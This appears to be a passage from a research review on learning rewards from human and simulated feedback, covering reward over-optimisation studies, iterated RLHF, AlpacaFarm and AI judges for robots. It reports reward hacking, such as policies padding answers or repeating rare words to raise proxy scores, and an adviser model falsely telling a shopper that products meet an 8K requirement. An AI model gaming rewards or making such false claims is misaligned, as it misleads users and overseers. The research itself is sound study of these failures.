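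We don't know whether the human-taught loops looked better. In simulation, the new method reached 88.4 per cent of the score of direct training with synthetic labels, but Merk and colleagues assumed that no true reward exists for the human-taught version. The annotator picked the best-looking stage of training, and no other observers compared the flights. The clearest advantage of human labels came in a second experiment, which used them to teach the drone a vertical figure of eight for which nobody had written a reward.

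### Ratings from fifty people

People can also guide an agent by rating it while it learns. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings from an earlier study in which 50 people watched agents learn three games from images: bowling, searching for treasure, and hide-and-seek. The participants gave ratings between −1 and 1 for five minutes on bowling and ten minutes on each of the other games. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the sum of the ratings and the game's own reward, which arrives only at the end of an attempt. After the person left, a model of the ratings supplied them instead.

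Ji and Chen found that the same person often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour, especially in the two longer games. They suggest that people change their standards during training. A participant might reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. Suppose someone rates wandering 0.4 and approaching the treasure 0.7 in the first minute, but −0.5 and 0.1 in the eighth. A model fitted to the raw ratings would be trained on data in which approaching the treasure late scored lower than wandering early.

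Their method converts the ratings into preferences within windows of ten consecutive ratings, or about five seconds. It compares all 45 possible pairs in a window and treats a difference of less than 5 per cent of the rating range as a tie. In the example, approaching the treasure ranks above wandering both times, so the change in standard no longer affects the labels. A change in ranking still produces contradictory labels.

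A second version of the method also accounts for differences between people. It fits a separate reward model for each participant, combines the models' predictions on pairs of clips by vote, and trains a final reward model on the results. In the more complex tasks, agents trained with this version performed better than agents trained on a dense reward that experts had designed to guide the agent at every step. The version without voting outperformed the older approach, which fits the raw ratings, only when participants gave good feedback.

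As in Enduro, human judgement guided the agents better than a reward written for the purpose. It did not replace the task reward, however, because the agents learned from both while the participants were watching. The experiment also needed 50 people for a reliable result, and Metcalf and colleagues likewise used 50 people for every label. Voting works well in a game where everyone wants the agent to find the treasure, but on a task that depends on taste, such as flying a graceful loop, it would overrule anyone who disagrees with the majority.

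## Experiments in which a learned reward plays the human

Language-model research usually has no environment reward, because no program can return the score that a reader would give an essay. A reward model fitted to human comparisons therefore often stands in for people. People could judge the essays themselves, but experimenters need very many judgements, because they grade the model repeatedly during training and the differences are often small. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that people are also too slow to return scores while training runs, and that nearly all earlier studies of reward over-optimization therefore simulated the human.

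### The gold reward model experiment

In the 2022 experiment described earlier, Gao and colleagues used a gold model both to label pairs of answers for training smaller reward models and to grade the results. OpenAI had already fitted the gold model to human comparisons. Like an oracle teacher, it always preferred the answer it scored higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the smaller models, called proxies, to 90,000 of its 100,000 labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

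Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

To put both kinds of optimisation on the same scale, they measured how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial policy $\pi_0$ using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy has not changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

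As this distance grew, the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the later damage, and their values differ between methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n this is $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

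Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it also fitted when they later tested it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could move further from the initial policy before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy whether the policy had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. Penalizing that distance had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

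### Why the gold score falls

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus an unrelated random error, the answer with the highest proxy score tends to have both a high gold score and a large positive error. When the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. This kind of noise therefore makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but cannot make it fall.

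Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy rewards length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after that stops helping. The feeding robot that pushed its spoon past the patient's mouth exploited the same kind of error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a cruder example, in which a policy repeats rare words that happen to raise the score.

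### Newer measurements

The 2022 experiment left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* answers this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

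$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The proof treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations, and $M$ comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers. No learner can reliably do better than picking the best answer it has information about, so the limit on $K$ should rise only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only about 40 per cent.

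For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for one based on $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so for that proxy the data are better evidence of slow growth than of the exact formula. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Growth in peak gold score had the same shape when the gold model's choices were sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of the labels. The experiments selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, leaving policy training and human preferences for later work.

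Gao and colleagues also predicted what would happen if an experimenter collected fresh labels during training, as the loop for robots does. Splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new proxy, gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The extra term $\beta d \log k$ is the benefit of relabelling, assuming $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and a 410-million-parameter policy. Over-optimisation shrank over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and every design still had a small amount after the fourth.

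Fitting each new proxy to all the labels collected so far worked far better than using only the latest ones. This may work less well with human raters. A gold model's scores don't change between rounds, so its old labels stay valid, whereas the people who rated game-playing agents for Ji and Chen seemed to change their standards within minutes.

The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions improved on both the proxy and the gold score until about step 240, when the gold score reached 31.2 per cent on a benchmark outside the training data. The proxy score then climbed to 72 per cent while the gold score declined, and by step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240.

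### Preference models as simulated labellers

Some experiments simulate the human with a preference model instead of a reward model. A preference model takes both answers together and returns the probability that the first is better. Unlike a reward model, it can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, as people sometimes do. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 700,000 pairs from public datasets, starting from LLaMA3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They say they would have preferred human labellers or a commercial model such as ChatGPT but could not afford either.

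They used a learned reward in place of a human, both to label answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy and to judge the trained policies on 3,000 new prompts. They also had GPT-4 compare the policies with a reference model on AlpacaEval 2, a separate set of prompts. DPO and IPO, listed in the table, train a policy directly on labelled pairs, without first fitting a reward model to them.

| Policy | Wins against offline IPO, judged by the preference model | Wins against the reference model, judged by GPT-4 |
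|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.36% |
| Online method, with new labels in each round | 78% | 17.67% |

Both judges ranked the online method first and the untrained policy last, though no human checked either set of results. IPO had a clear lead over DPO under the preference model, but the two did not differ under GPT-4. A ranking that depends on a gap of that size may therefore reflect the judge more than the methods. The online method also used the stand-in to pick the best of four candidate answers for each prompt. This is easy in simulation, but with people it would mean paying for more judgements.

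On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known answers, the preference model was right on 98.9 per cent of ordinary chat pairs but only 65.2 per cent of difficult ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The simulation treated the model's answers as correct by definition, even on such difficult pairs.

Papers differ in how large a reward model they use to simulate the human. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policies it judges. The argument is that real people may behave in ways too complex for the learner to capture, so the simulated human should too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses a preference model of 0.4 billion parameters as the ground truth for policies of 2.7 to 8 billion. This small model does about as well as some much larger ones on a preference benchmark. But a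 learner that can fully represent the simulated human has an easier task than one that learns from people, so a method may look better when the reward model is small.

A learned reward can also be a cheap source of labels for training a model that people will use. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained a chatbot this way because open-source projects can rarely pay for human feedback. Their chatbot won 31.3 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds of labelling, up from 22.5 per cent with a fixed set of labels. They evaluated it on outside benchmarks instead of scoring it with the reward model that had produced the labels.

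### Errors that the gold score cannot show

A gold model can label any number of pairs, and it reproduces some human habits because it learned from human choices. But the proxy may differ from the gold model, and the gold model may differ from people. Changes in the gold score measure only the first difference. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

Suppose a gold model adds 0.2 points for every extra hundred words, but readers don't care about length. A proxy that learns this bias correctly will lead the policy to write longer answers. With 500 more words, the gold score rises by 1 and readers are no happier. The experimenter records an improvement and no over-optimisation, because the proxy and the gold model agree. If the gold model did not reward length, the experimenter would have recorded the same policy as a failure.

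Length is a realistic example of a shared bias. Dong, Xiong and colleagues found that score correlated positively with length in both an existing reward model (0.19) and their own (0.06). They still saw answers grow much longer over repeated rounds of training, so a small shared bias is enough to cause drift if the policy can keep exploiting it.

The gold model and its proxies are more likely to share blind spots when they have a common origin. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all of theirs, and they warn that their results may not transfer to people because reward models' scores may be substantially correlated. *Revisiting scaling laws* uses a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, which should reduce the problem, though models from different companies can still learn similar tendencies from similar data.

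Feedback also depends on what the judge knows when giving it. In *RLHS* (2025), a language model advises shoppers, and Llama-3.1-70B plays a customer who makes a choice and gives feedback. In one example, an adviser trained on the customer's immediate reaction claimed that two products met a requirement for 8K resolution when neither did. A customer who has not yet tried the product may reward that claim. A larger gold model would not fix this, because the missing information is not in the conversation.

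### Whether the rankings hold with people

Defenders of the approach can accept all this and still argue that the gold score only has to rank methods correctly. If every method benefits equally from the judge's quirks, the best method in simulation will also be the best with people.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained policies from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on simulated labels and graded them with simulated judges, then repeated the process with crowdworkers in both roles. The simulated crowd consisted of 13 combinations of commercial language models and prompts, with a quarter of its training labels reversed to imitate human inconsistency. Without the reversals, the crowd agreed with the majority of three people on 65 per cent of pairs of responses, while a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66 per cent.

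The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
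| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The four methods that used preferences came out in the same order both times. The reported rank correlation of 0.98 is high partly because it includes models such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which almost any judge would place at the top and bottom. For the six policies in the table it is 0.94. The two models fine-tuned without preferences swapped places, which must be due to the judges because each was the same model in both columns. The researchers also kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with them on more than 70 per cent of test questions, so the human judges were fairly uniform.

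Dubois and colleagues also found over-optimisation with human labels and human judges. As policies scored higher on the learned reward, the judges liked them better up to a point and then less. This is the best support for Gao and colleagues' curve, because it does not depend on a gold model. The noisy simulated crowd reproduced the pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with people about as often as the crowd did. When GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, win rates kept rising, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, the opposite of the human result.

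Consistency seems to explain the difference. Dubois and colleagues compared a fresh answer with the majority of three others from the same source. The two differed 35 per cent of the time for people, 43 per cent for the noisy crowd and 10 per cent for the single prompt. Very consistent labels produce a better reward model, which takes longer to fail. Agreement with people on individual pairs is therefore not enough to show that a stand-in will rank methods correctly or indicate when to stop training.

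The noisy simulated annotators worked for comparing methods but not for training a good chatbot. A policy trained on their labels won 43 per cent of comparisons judged by humans, about the same as the 44 per cent it won before that training. A policy trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels won 50 per cent, and one trained on human labels won 55 per cent.

AlpacaFarm's successors have mostly borrowed its tools without repeating its human test. Wolf and colleagues used its instructions and graded with a gold model fitted to its human labels. The 2025 paper on behaviour-supported regularisation includes what it calls a non-synthetic setting, in which GPT-4o plays the human. PEARL's comparison with two teachers checked agreement on the labels of individual pairs, which the single GPT-4 prompt also had. The evidence that rankings transfer therefore comes largely from one study, which tested a handful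 of methods on short, single-turn requests with models that are now several years old.

### AI judges for robot behaviour

Control tasks have an environment reward, but some researchers replace it with an AI judge because real users will not have such a reward. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two judges. A language model reads the robot's positions and actions as text, and a vision-language model looks at key frames, such as those where the robot pauses or abruptly changes its motion. Text preserves the order of events but can leave out spatial detail, while still images preserve spatial detail but can lose the order of events.

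Each judge compares the same pair several times with the order of the clips shuffled, and its majority answer is used. The judge's confidence is normally the average of the confidence score the model outputs and the share of its answers that match the majority. If three of four answers favour one clip and the model's score is 0.8, the result is 0.775. When the two judges disagree, the method leans towards the vision model if the clips look very different, and towards the language model if they differ more in how unsteadily the robot moves. If both judges are unsure, the method gives no preference.

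On eight simulated tasks, the resulting agents outperformed agents taught by other AI judges and by scripted teachers that read the environment reward. The labels do not explain all of this advantage, because a language model also wrote example trajectories before training began. These gave the reward model better behavior to learn from than random actions, and the scripted teachers had no equivalent.

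Tu and colleagues tried two ways to improve on GPT-4o-mini's labels, which had matched the environment reward only 58.2 per cent of the time. First, they asked it about each pair of clips twice, once in each order, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. Label accuracy rose to 64.8 per cent. If each answer independently had a 58.2 per cent chance of being right, about 66 per cent of the matching answers would be right, so the gain is roughly what removing random errors would produce, while discarding nearly half the pairs.

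The judge's accuracy reached 72.3 per cent when the language model also wrote an improved version of one trajectory in each pair, which the program automatically labelled as better. Accuracy rose because the reward model learned faster, so the robot produced clips that were easier to tell apart, and not because the judge had improved. The invented trajectories did not have to be physically possible, since the program used them only to train the reward model. Agents trained this way succeeded about as often as those taught by the scripted teacher.

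These percentages measure agreement with the environment reward, which stands in for the human, but the drone annotator and the crowd that judged early clips for Metcalf and colleagues often disagreed with it too. An AI judge that matched those people exactly would score between 58 and 75 per cent, and one that scored 100 would be matching the environment reward instead. An experimenter would have to show the same clips to people to find out whether a judge that scores 72.3 per cent is making mistakes or judging as people do.
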